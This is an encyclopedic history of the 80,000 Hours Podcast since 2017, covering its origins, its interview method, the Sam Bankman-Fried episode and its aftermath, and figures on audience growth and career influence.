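# History of the 80,000 Hours Podcast since 2017

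## How 80,000 Hours came to start a podcast in 2017

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show about large global problems and how people can use their careers to address them. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours released the first episode in June 2017, hosted by Rob Wiblin, its director of research. 80,000 Hours invites academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers to discuss the case for working on different problems, and the conversations usually run well past an hour. Many include practical advice on what to study or where to apply, because the organisation's main work is careers advice.

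### The organisation behind the show

80,000 Hours began with a talk in Oxford in February 2011, when Benjamin Todd, then a student, and the philosopher Will MacAskill spoke to 20 or 25 people about which careers do the most good. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd recalled that perhaps six people in the audience went on to change their careers completely. In the summer of 2011, a few of them joined MacAskill in setting up a group called High Impact Careers, which took its present name that autumn. MacAskill had opened a paper by saying that a career lasts about 70,000 hours. A professor of poetry whom Todd knew thought 80,000 had a better rhythm, and the figure was still roughly accurate.

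The idea behind the talk came from comparing charities. Todd and MacAskill were both active in Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. One of its founders, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, had argued that the best charities might do a thousand times as much good as others with the same money. Todd reasoned that if this was true, careers must differ about as widely, since people can choose which charity to work for. In 2011, the people around these groups settled on the name "effective altruism" for the wider project of using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. They founded the Centre for Effective Altruism as a home for the project. In 2017, 80,000 Hours was still legally part of the Centre, though it mostly ran itself.

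Some of the founders also wanted an organisation that could speak prominently about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Giving What We Can did not want to lead with that subject. These founders' concern rested on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which early members debated heatedly. According to the show notes for the podcast's sixth episode, in September 2017, Ord argued that only a small fraction of the people whose welfare matters are alive today, and that the present generation will largely decide what kind of world the others get, or whether they exist at all. He and Wiblin also discussed two common objections: that benefits to future people count for less than benefits to people alive now, and that nobody can do much for future generations beyond the usual efforts to improve the present.

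80,000 Hours first became known in late 2011, when it won press coverage by claiming that a banker who gives money away can do more good than a charity worker. It called this approach "earning to give". The original talk had also covered research, government and advocacy, but by Todd's account nobody remembered that half, and for years people mistook earning to give for the organisation's whole message. Todd came to see this as a serious drawback.

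80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes a similar misreading. Readers had taken the organisation's advice to build up skills and credentials early as a reason to go into consulting, which the staff rarely thought was the best choice. The staff concluded that such misunderstandings were partly unavoidable when complex ideas reach a mass audience, and that they should lean towards personal contact and long formats over short articles that people share. The passage does not mention the podcast, but the reasoning suits a show made of long conversations.

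By the end of 2017 the organisation had eight full-time staff, had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and was on course to spend about $767,000 that year. Its website offered a free career guide for newcomers, "problem profiles" on global problems, "career reviews" of particular jobs, and a new job board. Readers could also apply for free one-on-one coaching, which the organisation later renamed advising.

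### Recordings in place of articles

Wiblin attributes the podcast to laziness. In an interview about four years after the launch, which 80,000 Hours released as the first episode of a second show, Wiblin said the staff had picked five or ten problems and begun to study each more closely. People already working on those problems had the most useful knowledge, so Wiblin kept interviewing them and condensing what they said into articles. Writing the articles was slow, and Wiblin remembered thinking, "Can't I just not write these articles?" The interviews were happening anyway, so the staff could simply put the audio online.

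Wiblin was joking at his own expense, years later, but the records from 2017 support much of what he said. In its December review, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 80% of the effort behind its podcasts, career reviews and problem profiles went into communication and the rest into research, so cutting down the write-up saved time on the largest part of the work. Biosecurity is the clearest example of interviews taking the place of written work. When the staff listed what they had learned that year about careers in the field, they cited two podcast interviews as their published work, while an update of the written profile on biological risks was left until 2018.

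The first episode fits this account less neatly because it supplemented a long article instead of replacing one. Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a careers guide for the website, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Wiblin recorded the interview to ask the questions that remained after the guide was finished.

Donor funding also mattered, because a show that depends on advertising or subscriptions loses out by spending half an hour on job advice that only a handful of listeners can use. Wiblin said the podcast could run such a segment even if its audience was only six people.

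### The first episodes

The interview with Brundage appeared on 5 June 2017 according to the podcast feed, and on 6 June according to the website. The feed also has a three-minute trailer dated 1 May 2017, but its text must have been written later, because it recommends episodes as late as number 71.

AI policy was thus the show's first subject. In the conversation, which Wiblin published as *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Brundage aimed to map which kinds of misuse were already plausible, from weaponised consumer drones to surveillance by authoritarian states, and made little attempt to predict dates. Brundage singled out one long-term problem: a company or country that fears losing a race to build powerful AI has a reason to skimp on safety, even when researchers know what the safe methods are. As a possible remedy, Brundage suggested giving developers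 access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, but warned that the idea was not fully worked out. Wiblin then asked how a newcomer could learn the subject, and what a policy researcher would do all day at an AI laboratory such as DeepMind or OpenAI.

The second episode, released on 21 June, was an archived 2015 interview with the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter, conducted by Wiblin and a colleague, Jess Whittlestone. It is close to a general introduction to effective altruism. In Wiblin's *David Spiegelhalter on risk, statistics, and improving the public understanding of science* (2017), Whittlestone raises a standard objection, that nobody can really tell which charities or careers do the most good. Spiegelhalter replies that people used to say the same about health care. Britain's National Health Service now pays for a new treatment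 without much argument if it provides a year of healthy life for less than about £20,000, and resists above roughly £30,000. Spiegelhalter says that this method is imperfect but explicit, and that it has helped to push down drug prices.

An episode on technical AI safety followed on 21 July, with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. He argued that researchers can learn a good deal from weak systems, because a simple program playing a video game and a very powerful system can fail in the same way if the designers of either specify the wrong goal. He thought AI could destroy humanity but disagreed with those who considered this the default outcome. The second half was careers advice. To test whether they were suited to the work, listeners could take a model from a recent paper and try to get it running quickly, at home if necessary.

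The podcast covered AI policy and AI safety from the start, but AI was the main subject of only two of the sixteen episodes in the feed for 2017, one on each topic. Two episodes dealt with pandemics and two with farm animals. Others covered quantitative trading as a way of earning to give, forecasting, computer security, and the testing of anti-poverty programmes. Episodes ranged in length from 33 minutes, for the Spiegelhalter interview, to three and a quarter hours, for the one on ending factory farming.

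Many of the guests came from 80,000 Hours' own network. Ord had helped to found effective altruism, and four others worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that supplied half of 80,000 Hours' funding that year. These connections made it easy to find well-informed guests quickly, but they also meant that the early show drew heavily on people who already shared much of the organisation's outlook.

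Production was simple. Wiblin worked alone for about 14 episodes, until Keiran Harris joined as producer. Harris remembered the early method as sitting down with someone and turning on a digital recorder. The web pages had a short introduction, some links and a rough transcript; the Spiegelhalter transcript marks several phrases as "inaudible". In his introduction to the third episode, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Wiblin apologised for the sound quality, gave an email address for feedback, and said the team was still working out how podcasts could best help its readers. Julia Galef, who had hosted her own podcast since 2010, was a guest in September, and one of the topics was whether running a podcast is a good idea.

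### From reader to career change

The launch coincided with a change in what 80,000 Hours was trying to achieve. Its main measure of success was the "plan change", which it counted when a person reported switching career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change by its size, so a new choice of graduate course or a Giving What We Can pledge might earn 0.1 or 1, and a move into one of the organisation's favoured careers might earn 10. During 2017 the staff came to believe that this scale undervalued large changes, and that one rated 10 might be worth a hundred rated 1. From June they focused only on large changes.

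They used the word "upgrading" for the process of turning an interested reader into someone with a job in a favoured field. It worked in this order:

1. Researchers agreed on a list of "priority paths", careers that they considered especially valuable and that people usually overlook. AI safety, AI policy and work on biological risks were all on it.
2. Writers made the case for each path and explained who would suit it and how to get in. They did this in career reviews, problem profiles and the podcast.
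3. Staff promoted the material to existing readers and to the effective altruism community, and invited people to apply for coaching.
4. Coaches chose the applicants they could help most. Each filled in preparatory questions and then had a call of 30 to 60 minutes, first to narrow down the options and then to arrange introductions to specialists, employers or sources of funding.
5. Staff followed up and counted the plan changes that resulted.

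The staff had seen this work on a small scale with their profile on AI. About 3,000 people a month viewed the page, which ended with an offer to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, and it brought in one or two excellent candidates for coaching each month. This made coaching more productive per hour than the workshops they had been running, and they stopped running the workshops.

80,000 Hours published figures for September 2017, which it considered a typical month.

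| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 162,640 | |
| Visitors who spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applications for coaching | 225 | 7% |
| Applicants the coaches most wanted | 43 | 19% |
| People coached | 41 | 95% |
| Changes rated 10 that staff expected within 18 months | 8 | 20% |

About one in every 4,000 visitors to the site received coaching. Costs for the month were $65,000, or roughly $8,100 per expected large plan change. The last row is a rough forecast.

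The top rows count only website visitors, so someone who heard an episode in an app and never opened the website does not appear at all. Someone who heard one and then applied appears only from the third row down. The rows also do not follow a single group of people from top to bottom. Of the 274 most promising applicants that year, 48% came through appeals on the website and 23% through effective altruism conferences, and the staff did not know the source of 15%. That breakdown does not list the podcast separately.

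The podcast was certainly meant to support the upgrading process. In 13 of the 16 sets of show notes from 2017, 80,000 Hours invited listeners to apply for coaching, often for the field the episode covered. The December review reports 15 podcasts up to the end of November, ten of them on top priority paths, and lists them first among the year's improvements to upgrading.

There was little evidence at that point that the podcast had changed anyone's career. The staff recorded 50 plan changes rated 10 in 2017, up from 19 in 2016, but such a change took about two years on average from a person's first contact with the website. Most of those 50 people had therefore found 80,000 Hours long before the podcast began. The review connects the podcast to plan changes only in biological risk, where it mentions the episodes as a way people had learned how to contribute. All these counts also depend on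 people's own judgement of what had influenced them, and Todd later conceded that the organisation's influence in its early cases was quite debatable.

For 2018, the staff planned more episodes for their most engaged users. They also planned to cover more of the questions they needed answered for their own research, such as which jobs within each priority path were best and who was suited to them.

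## The interview method, the topics and the team, 2017 to 2024

By late 2021, Wiblin and Harris had turned the simple recordings of 2017 into a routine that occupied four people. They described it to Kearney Capuano and Aaron Bergman, two students who were starting their own podcast at Georgetown University. 80,000 Hours (2022) released the conversation on 28 February 2022 as *Rob and Keiran on the philosophy of The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. They probably recorded it the previous autumn, because Wiblin calls a September 2021 episode recent and says he recorded one the day before about whether humanity could recover from a collapse, a subject the show covered in November 2021. The interview is friendly, but both men volunteer many faults.

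### How an episode was made

Harris thought the choice of guest mattered more than anything that came later. He said an episode could still work despite a dull section or technical problems, but not with the wrong guest. He advised new podcasters to consider a 20-minute test call first, and to turn down both brilliant people who could not explain their ideas and good talkers with little to say.

The team prepared heavily and, according to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, sometimes had five to ten pages of questions left over after an interview. They looked for things the guest had not discussed elsewhere. Harris warned that an interviewer who has read five of a guest's papers easily forgets that the listeners have read none, so he suggested writing down the first, naive questions before losing them. Wiblin had learned to drop questions that no guest could answer. Some animal advocates, for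 example, wanted him to find out exactly how to weigh one species' experiences against another's.

Guests could see the questions in advance and strike out any they disliked. During the recording, Wiblin tried to keep them away from their notes, because he found that people sound as if they are lecturing as soon as they look at text. Harris asked guests to stop every couple of minutes so that Wiblin could say something. Harris also criticised Wiblin for asking two questions at once, which invites a very long answer.

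The writer Cal Newport spoke so fluently that Harris used almost all of a two-hour conversation. With less practised guests, the team might record for 10 to 14 hours to make a two-hour episode. Ben Cordell, the audio engineer, removed filler words and false starts. Harris then cut unproductive questions and rearranged the rest to put the most engaging part first, even if it came from the third hour. He disliked it when speakers referred back to earlier remarks because this made sections harder to move.

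Guests also received a transcript and could cut or re-record anything they wanted. Katy Moore, who had taken over the work from Sofia Davis-Fogel, prepared the polished transcripts for the website.

### Why the interviews lasted for hours

Many episodes ran to three, four or five hours. Wiblin, who trained as an economist, said this was partly because reading a guest's book, finding a time and setting up the microphones take the same effort for a 20-minute interview as for a four-hour one, so a few long interviews yield more than many short ones. Harris was thinking more about what guests say, since people who appear on many podcasts often have about an hour of familiar material and run out of it in a three-hour interview. The team was also happy to let an author finish a round of other shows first, or to put an existing lecture at the start of an episode and spend the interview on what came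 after.

Some listeners asked for half-hour episodes instead of four-hour ones. Wiblin suggested they read the key points on the website. Harris admitted that a few subjects were very hard to follow without graphs, and that he and Wiblin could miss this because they already knew the material from preparing.

Interviews usually ended with a practical section on careers, where Wiblin asked what listeners could do and sometimes what 80,000 Hours should recommend to its readers. Harris believed most people listened for entertainment. He compared each episode to a raffle ticket, because someone who had never thought about voting reform might find after 90 minutes that they wanted to work on it.

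### What the show covered

Wiblin was wary of topical subjects. He wanted most episodes to stay interesting for a year or more, perhaps even five, and thought that the media tend to focus on one story while more pressing things go unreported. He acknowledged COVID-19 as an exception. The show released a bonus episode on the new coronavirus in February 2020 and an "emergency episode" in March, with Wiblin and his colleague Howie Lempel. Interviews on misinformation and on India's response followed over the next few months. By late 2021, Wiblin thought the show had possibly done too much on pandemics, since newspapers were now covering them too. The war in Ukraine became another exception in March 2022, when the show released an interview on why Russia had invaded.

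Wiblin was also reluctant to invite politicians, because he thought they were too well trained in caution to speak candidly. Senior people in large organisations posed a similar problem, because they would have to cut anything interesting to keep their jobs. He preferred to note their names and invite them once they had resigned or retired.

The team did not apply this strictly. Andrew Yang, who had run for US president, appeared in December 2021. In August 2023, Jan Leike, who was working on OpenAI's effort to make superintelligent AI safe, discussed that work. A year later, Nick Joseph of Anthropic discussed whether his company's safety policy was good enough. Both subjects were important to the show's audience, but Leike and Joseph had the kind of employer to satisfy that Wiblin had warned about.

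Guests on the show held different views about AI safety. In June 2020, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed flaws that he believed made current AI designs unsafe. The next month, the researcher Ben Garfinkel discussed weaknesses in the classic arguments for worrying about AI. Wiblin said in 2021 that people might be surprised at how little the show had covered the subject. He and Harris reviewed the balance of topics every quarter.

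Personal stories were rarer. Wiblin preferred to ask how people solve problems, and he thought science journalism already dwells on how researchers feel because a wide audience can understand feelings more easily than biology. The main exception was episode 100, in May 2021, which Harris recorded with Lempel about building a career while living with depression, anxiety and imposter syndrome. Harris said it became the show's most popular episode, judging by listening time and feedback.

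#### The charge of elitism

Harris also saw the Lempel episode as a partial answer to what he called perhaps the most serious criticism of the show, that it was too elitist. Listeners who hear that AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is vitally important may conclude that they have nothing to contribute because they can't do that research. Harris thought the show still had to reach the few who could do it. He hoped that covering many other problems would help everyone else, and that hearing about Lempel's difficulties would make him seem less intimidating, despite his Yale degree and daunting CV.

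Wiblin pointed out that the comparison with guests is unfair, because the team chooses each guest's strongest subject and edits out the mistakes. The economist Mushtaq Khan, who had impressed listeners with his command of his field, had worked in it for about 35 years. This explains why guests seem so formidable, but the jobs they describe are still hard to get, and Wiblin said he saw no simple solution.

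#### The charge of longtermist bias

Wiblin expected the most common complaint to be that most episodes took a longtermist view, and he agreed that they did. He estimated that global development received about half of the donations from people who identified with effective altruism but was the subject of only about 10% of episodes. He said 80,000 Hours believed longtermism to be largely true and that hiding this would betray its views. He accepted that the show might be wasting a lot of its impact if longtermism is wrong. Harris added that they had noticed the gap and recorded several episodes on global health and development that year.

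This defence works less well for a separate feed that 80,000 Hours launched in April 2021. The feed, called "Effective Altruism: An Introduction", contained ten selected episodes, none of them on animal welfare or global development. Harris said the team had meant to show how 80,000 Hours itself approaches the ideas. But the title suggested an introduction to the whole movement, in which both causes are popular, and people objected. In response, the team planned a second collection on ten global problems.

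### The case for a collaborative interview

Wiblin called the interviews collaborations with the guest and readily admitted that they were "softball" by ordinary journalistic standards. He argued that this made people more candid. Guests who fear that a careless phrase will spread on social media have to explain what they think while imagining how someone might use it against them. If they can cut the phrase later, they can leave that worry until after the interview. Harris thought that people without this protection would always be too careful, because one mistake could be a disaster while a bolder answer might make the interview only 15% better.

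When Wiblin disagreed with a guest, he usually raised the objection once, let the guest reply and moved on, because he had found that pressing further mostly produced the same answer. He recognised that some listeners took his silence for agreement. He had never held a real debate on the show, and blamed this partly on his cowardice about disagreeing with someone in front of a large audience.

The approach is hardest to defend for powerful guests. Wiblin granted that there are good reasons to ask such people hard questions, but thought that even Joe Biden, then US president, might reveal more in a collaborative interview. Biden would refuse a hostile interview or evade the questions, but he might at least explain his priorities if he had the right to cut his gaffes. A collaborative interview is a reasonable way to learn how someone sees the world but a poor way to check their claims about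 their own conduct, and listeners cannot know what a guest has removed.

Much therefore depends on whom the team invites, and Wiblin had noticed a bias in his own choices. He tends to favour markets, so he struggled to think of guests with opposing views whom he expected to be persuasive. Khan, who favoured more government intervention, was a welcome exception. A host who picks guests he finds convincing, and then helps them make their best case, will have trouble correcting a mistake in that choice.

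### The interview with Sam Bankman-Fried

Wiblin made such a mistake with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Wiblin interviewed him in February 2022 and released the conversation that April. Over the previous two years, Bankman-Fried had become the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. He was also a success story for 80,000 Hours. As a student he had discussed his career with MacAskill and Todd, who suggested earning to give among other options. In the interview transcript, Wiblin describes a vegan billionaire who lives with roommates and sleeps on a beanbag at the office, and tells listeners where to apply for his foundation's money.

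#### Questions about risk

Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried why he had taken such a high-risk approach. He replied that doing good has no declining returns, since "more good is more good", and that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. He had started FTX believing it had a 20% chance of success, and said this made him the most optimistic person at the company.

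Wiblin agreed with the reasoning and gave an example. Suppose someone with $10 billion can bet it all on an even chance of ending up with $20 billion or nothing. The average outcome is still $10 billion. For someone spending the money on themselves, the bet would be madness, because a second $10 billion would add little to their life and losing the first would ruin it. For someone giving the money away, Wiblin said, it was "not so crazy", because on the scale of one person's fortune each extra dollar does almost as much good as the last. The blog post published with the episode went further, calling it "totally rational" to prefer a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, worth $1.5 billion on average, to the certainty of donating $1 billion.

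The argument fails if money does less good as more of it becomes available. The second $10 billion is then worth less than the first to a charity too, so taking the even bet does less good on average than declining it. In the later show notes, 80,000 Hours linked to Wiblin's clarifications about diminishing returns and weaknesses in how the episode had discussed them. Wiblin said he had meant to endorse thinking in terms of expected value, not maximising the expected number of dollars, and that the lack of clarity was his fault. He also said that interviews are a chance to explore ideas and do not set out the staff's settled views. That is fair in general, but Wiblin had offered this example himself.

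The example also covered only the donor's own money and left out the losses a failed gamble could cause other people, such as the customers of an exchange.

#### Questions about conduct

Wiblin asked some sceptical questions. He wondered whether frequent trading was bad for ordinary investors, and asked for useful products outside finance that depended on cryptocurrency technology. Bankman-Fried conceded that there were basically none yet, and the format was meant to produce this kind of candour. A listener asked, through Wiblin, whether Bankman-Fried's money had come from something harmful. Bankman-Fried thought his business had probably been good for the world. Another listener worried about one man holding perhaps a third of the wealth committed to effective altruism, and Wiblin suggested that such a donor might pay people to criticise him.

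Wiblin was gentler when he questioned whether Bankman-Fried would really give his fortune away. Bankman-Fried said he had donated between $50 million and $100 million so far and proposed checking again in a year. Wiblin then gave his own reason for believing him, that Bankman-Fried had no interest in expensive cars or yachts.

Wiblin also knew that a group of early staff had become disillusioned and left. He asked how Bankman-Fried had coped with this personally. Bankman-Fried said it had helped to understand what had gone wrong, and Wiblin did not ask what that was. Shortly afterwards, Wiblin skipped most of the recent history of FTX because Bankman-Fried had covered it in other interviews. The show usually avoided repetition this way, but here it left out the part of the story in which the company's conduct mattered most.

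Bankman-Fried was asked for the odds that he would end up giving less than $1 billion. He said they were below 10% and that something "real bad" would have to happen. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

#### After the collapse

80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) condemned any immoral or illegal actions and acknowledged that the organisation had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success. Staff began removing passages that presented him as a good example, but kept some for transparency. On 17 November they put a notice above the interview transcript saying they no longer endorsed this portrayal. By 24 November Wiblin had given his own thoughts in a separate episode. In its show notes, 80,000 Hours pointed listeners to an older interview on why breaking rules is a bad idea even for a good cause. Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the Bankman-Fried episode on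 1 December, and by mid-December US authorities had charged Bankman-Fried.

A critic writing as Oli H thought Wiblin had most likely misled the audience on purpose when the interview discussed Bankman-Fried's frugality. In a discussion headed *I think I made a mistake to publicly affiliate 80,000 Hours* with Bankman-Fried, Wiblin quoted his own November 2022 reply that he was "very saddened" by the suggestion. The transcript shows that Wiblin brought up the roommates and the beanbag himself, and that Bankman-Fried admitted to liking nice apartments, but it isn't enough to establish what Wiblin knew.

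A tougher interview might well have uncovered nothing, but it could still have stopped Wiblin from vouching for his guest, and the organisation came to regret this public support. In a summary of its work in 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said that it felt "humbled" by having held him up as an example. In *How 80,000 Hours has changed some of our advice*, published in May 2023, staff wrote that they had linked their reputation with his (80,000 Hours, 2023). The collapse also disrupted the organisation's management. Lempel, who had replaced Todd as chief executive in May 2022, went on leave to run the British arm of Effective Ventures, the group to which 80,000 Hours then belonged.

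### From two people to a larger team

Harris had no podcasting experience when Todd asked him to help Wiblin. He had been a professional poker player and then a psychology student, and was copy-editing for the website. By late 2021 he managed Cordell and Moore, and Wiblin said Harris would be very difficult to replace. Wiblin was the usual host but still introduced himself as head of research in the Bankman-Fried episode.

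The conversation with the Georgetown students was the first episode of 80k After Hours, a second feed that started in February 2022. Early episodes included advice for students and a discussion with two of the organisation's careers advisers. Later topics included shrimp welfare, forecasting the war in Ukraine, and running effective altruism groups at universities. 80,000 Hours also planned a scripted podcast with a different host as one of its experiments for 2023.

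Luisa Rodriguez gradually became the main feed's second regular host. She had been a guest in November 2021, when she explained why global catastrophes seemed unlikely to kill everyone. Her first interview credit in 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* is from June 2022, for a conversation with Lewis Dartnell about rebuilding after an apocalypse. Her credits become regular in February 2023, covering 14 of that year's 33 numbered interviews and 23 of the 34 from January to November 2024, so the show no longer relied on Wiblin to conduct most of its interviews.

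80,000 Hours last credited Harris in November 2024, on episode 210, which was about helping wild animals. By then it had credited him on 204 episodes of the main podcast and 13 of 80k After Hours.

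## How large the audience grew and what listeners did with their careers

The podcast's audience grew throughout the years covered by the table below. Wiblin reported downloads for 2017 and 2018. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours instead estimated the hours people spent listening and watching from 2020 onward. Neither set of figures covers 2019.

| Year | New interviews | Downloads | Listening hours | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber |
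|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (from June) | | 87,600 | | 4,600 | |
| 2018 | | 517,100 | | 10,500 | |
| 2020 | 24 | | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 29 | | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 33 | | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 31 | | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 45 | | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 |
| November 2025 | | | | about 127,000 | |

### Downloads in the first two years

Wiblin warned that downloads greatly overstate listening. The totals include downloads by bots, by people who stop after a few seconds, and by apps that fetch every new episode whether or not anyone plays it. He thought these made up a fairly constant share of the total, so the figures could still show growth from year to year. Average monthly downloads more than tripled from 2017 to 2018. The annual total rose almost sixfold, partly because the show had existed for less than seven months of 2017.

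The average episode lasted 1.61 hours in 2017 and 1.97 hours in 2018. If every download in 2018 had been played in full, people would have spent about a million hours listening to the show, nearly eight times the estimate for 2020, when the podcast had at least twice as many subscribers.

The early subscriber figures are ambiguous. Wiblin labelled them "net new" subscribers but described them as the highest number recorded at any point in the year. The show had about 15,100 subscribers by the end of 2018 if the figures are net additions, or 10,500 if they are yearly peaks. In a progress review that October, 80,000 Hours (2018) put the number at nearly 12,000, "though imperfectly measured". That is too high for yearly peaks and consistent with net additions, but it doesn't settle the matter. The review's average of 10,300 downloads a week agrees well with Wiblin's download total for the year.

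The same review ranked recent episodes by a mix of downloads, listening time and how much of each episode people finished. Spencer Greenberg's interview on answering everyday questions scientifically came first, and Tara Mac Aulay's on "the audacity to fix things" came second. Advisers who rated the episodes ranked the same two highest, in the opposite order.

### Listening hours since 2020

Between 2020 and 2024, listening hours and subscribers both roughly tripled. Hours grew by 52% in 2021 and 40% in 2022, then by only 11% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. The 2024 total was 374,880 hours, which 80,000 Hours compares to about 43 people listening day and night for the whole year. This total doesn't show how many people listened, since about 3,700 people hearing 100 hours each would produce roughly the same figure as 375,000 people hearing one hour each.

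Hours per subscriber are more revealing. Even the 2021 figure of 4.8 hours amounts to only about two episodes a year, since the median item on the feed lasts 2 hours and 20 minutes. Some people follow the show closely, so many subscribers must hardly listen at all.

The fall from 4.8 hours to 3.8 is harder to interpret. The hours cover all of the organisation's podcast feeds and include listening by people who never subscribed. The subscriber count covers only the original feed on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube, and may count people twice if they follow it on two of these. A surge of new subscribers late in a year could also lower the ratio without anyone losing interest. If the counts are year-end totals, averaging the start and end of each year accounts for this, and the ratio still falls from 5.3 to 4.2. Probably either the typical subscriber listened a little less or more subscribers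 stopped listening without unsubscribing.

80,000 Hours calls all these figures its current best guesses and says some differ from earlier reviews because its tracking changed. The podcast figures seem fairly stable. The organisation's review of 2021 and 2022 reported that listening time doubled between 2020 and 2022, and the newer figures show a 2.1-fold increase. The figures for one-on-one calls changed more. The older review reported that calls tripled over those two years, while the newer table shows a fivefold rise, from 284 to 1,423.

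### New interviews and other items on the feed

The podcast's main feed includes many items that are not interviews. At the start of June 2026, it held 338 items, or about 760 hours of audio. The numbered interviews had reached only 240 in late March. About nine of the 17 items released between 3 March and 2 June were full interviews. The others were short monologues, narrated articles and a four-hour compilation on global health. The numbering had reached 258 by November 2026, when Wiblin released *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a monologue.

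The interview counts in the table also don't exactly match the episode numbering. The review lists 31 interviews for 2023, when the show released 33 numbered ones, and 45 for 2024, when it had released 34 numbered ones by the end of November. The rise in 2024 may therefore be partly due to what staff chose to count.

In a November 2025 job advertisement, *Open positions to grow our podcast team*, 80,000 Hours said that its episodes reach "tens or hundreds of thousands of people". The listening hours suggest that most of these people heard only part of an episode, even allowing for growth in 2025. If all the listening in 2024 had gone to that year's 45 interviews and none to older episodes, each interview would have received about 8,300 hours, enough for some 3,600 complete plays at the median length.

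### The growing share of YouTube

Most of the recent growth came from YouTube, after the team decided in late 2024 to prioritise video. YouTube accounted for 20% of the podcast's engagement time in 2024, or about 75,000 hours. The remaining 300,000 hours were slightly below the 2023 total for all platforms, which is consistent with the organisation's statement that listening on audio platforms had stayed mostly flat.

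By June 2025, YouTube's share was 64%. The show set a monthly record that March, 43% above the previous one, and beat it by 59% in June. At mid-year, 80,000 Hours estimated that 2025 was running at an annual rate of 560,000 hours, about 50% more than in 2024, but this projection was based on part of a year that included both record months. According to the November job advertisement, which didn't define listenership, it was around 60% higher than in the same period of 2024. Subscribers had grown by about 28% since the 2024 count.

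The organisation thought the growth on YouTube might be "less exciting" than growth elsewhere because the audience there may be less engaged. An hour counts the same in the total whether it comes from someone who hears every episode or from 12 people who each watch five minutes, but the difference could matter a great deal for a show that hopes to influence careers.

Figures for 2026 are sparse. According to the *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis* by OutlierKit, a company that sells data on video channels, the main channel had 82,400 subscribers and 9.9 million lifetime views on 8 September 2026. A year earlier it had fewer than about 50,000 subscribers. The channel also carries non-podcast videos, one of which, on whether AI could wipe out humanity, accounts for 2.4 million of the views. OutlierKit's comparisons imply that a typical recent upload gets about 3,400 views, but a video about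 a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face got 184,000, so a few popular videos can raise the totals substantially.

### The podcast beside the website and advising

In 2020, people spent 108,737 hours on the website and only slightly more on the podcast. By 2024, the website had grown to 157,239 hours, and the podcast had more than twice as many. The podcast accounted for about 65% of the organisation's 578,733 engagement hours that year. That total also includes videos, books and audio articles, but excludes advising, the job board and most time from paid marketing.

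The website received 6.6 million visits in 2024, lasting less than a minute and a half on average. Someone who hears an entire interview spends about as long with the organisation's ideas as 100 average visits to the site combined. But time spent is a poor guide to the relative value of the podcast and the website, because a visitor who finds the right job listing in one minute may benefit more than a listener who enjoys two hours on a subject they will never work in.

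Engagement hours are also a poor basis for comparing costs. A reader of the review, which 80,000 Hours also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, divided the organisation's spending by its engagement hours and got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18.00 for 2024. The spending includes advising and the job board, which add nothing to the hours, so the result overstates the cost of an hour of content. It also does not isolate the cost of the podcast.

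Advising works on a far smaller scale than the podcast. Advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, or one for about every 285 hours people spent on the podcast. Each call deals with one person's situation, and those who had calls rated their usefulness at 6.03 out of 7.

Applications for advising rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024, from 909 to 9,444, while podcast hours tripled. Some of the growth may have come from the podcast, which had invited listeners to apply from the beginning. But 80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, and its newsletter list tripled between 2020 and 2024, so these could also have produced applicants. The number of calls is an even weaker measure of the podcast's effect because it depends on how many advisers are available. 80,000 Hours had four advisers and planned about 300 calls for the next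 quarter, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025.

### What listeners report about their careers

In 2020, 80,000 Hours still listed the podcast among the programmes it hoped would increase the number of plan changes. The 2025 review measures the podcast mainly by interviews, hours and subscribers, which don't show whether listeners changed careers. The most useful evidence on careers comes from surveys by two other organisations.

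Open Philanthropy, a major funder of 80,000 Hours, ran a survey in 2023 that asked what had led people to take an interest in work on global catastrophic risks. Michelle Hutchinson, who became the podcast's director in 2025, summarised the results for 80,000 Hours that November. Respondents named 80,000 Hours as a leading influence, and 45% of those it had significantly influenced said the podcast was an important part of that influence.

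The 45% applies only to people who already credited 80,000 Hours. If those people were half of the sample, for instance, about 22% of all respondents would have cited the podcast. Hutchinson did not give the proportion, the number of respondents or the exact question. The wording could affect the result. In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked in several ways what had been important in people's path to longtermist work, and the measures of influence varied with the question. Its respondents were a selected group who already did such work or were interested in it.

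The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024. It asked them which factors had most improved their ability to have an impact over the previous 12 months, and let them choose as many as they liked. Among those who chose at least one, 34% chose 80,000 Hours, counting its website, podcast, job board and advising together. Only personal contact with other effective altruists was chosen more often, at 42%.

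The podcast alone was chosen by 15.3% of men, 10% of women and 7.6% of other respondents, or roughly 13 or 14% overall. Hutchinson wrote that it came out similarly to things like EA Global, the movement's main conference series. This seems right for EA Global alone, which comes to about 14% by a similar calculation, but including the locally organised EAGx conferences raises the figure to 23%.

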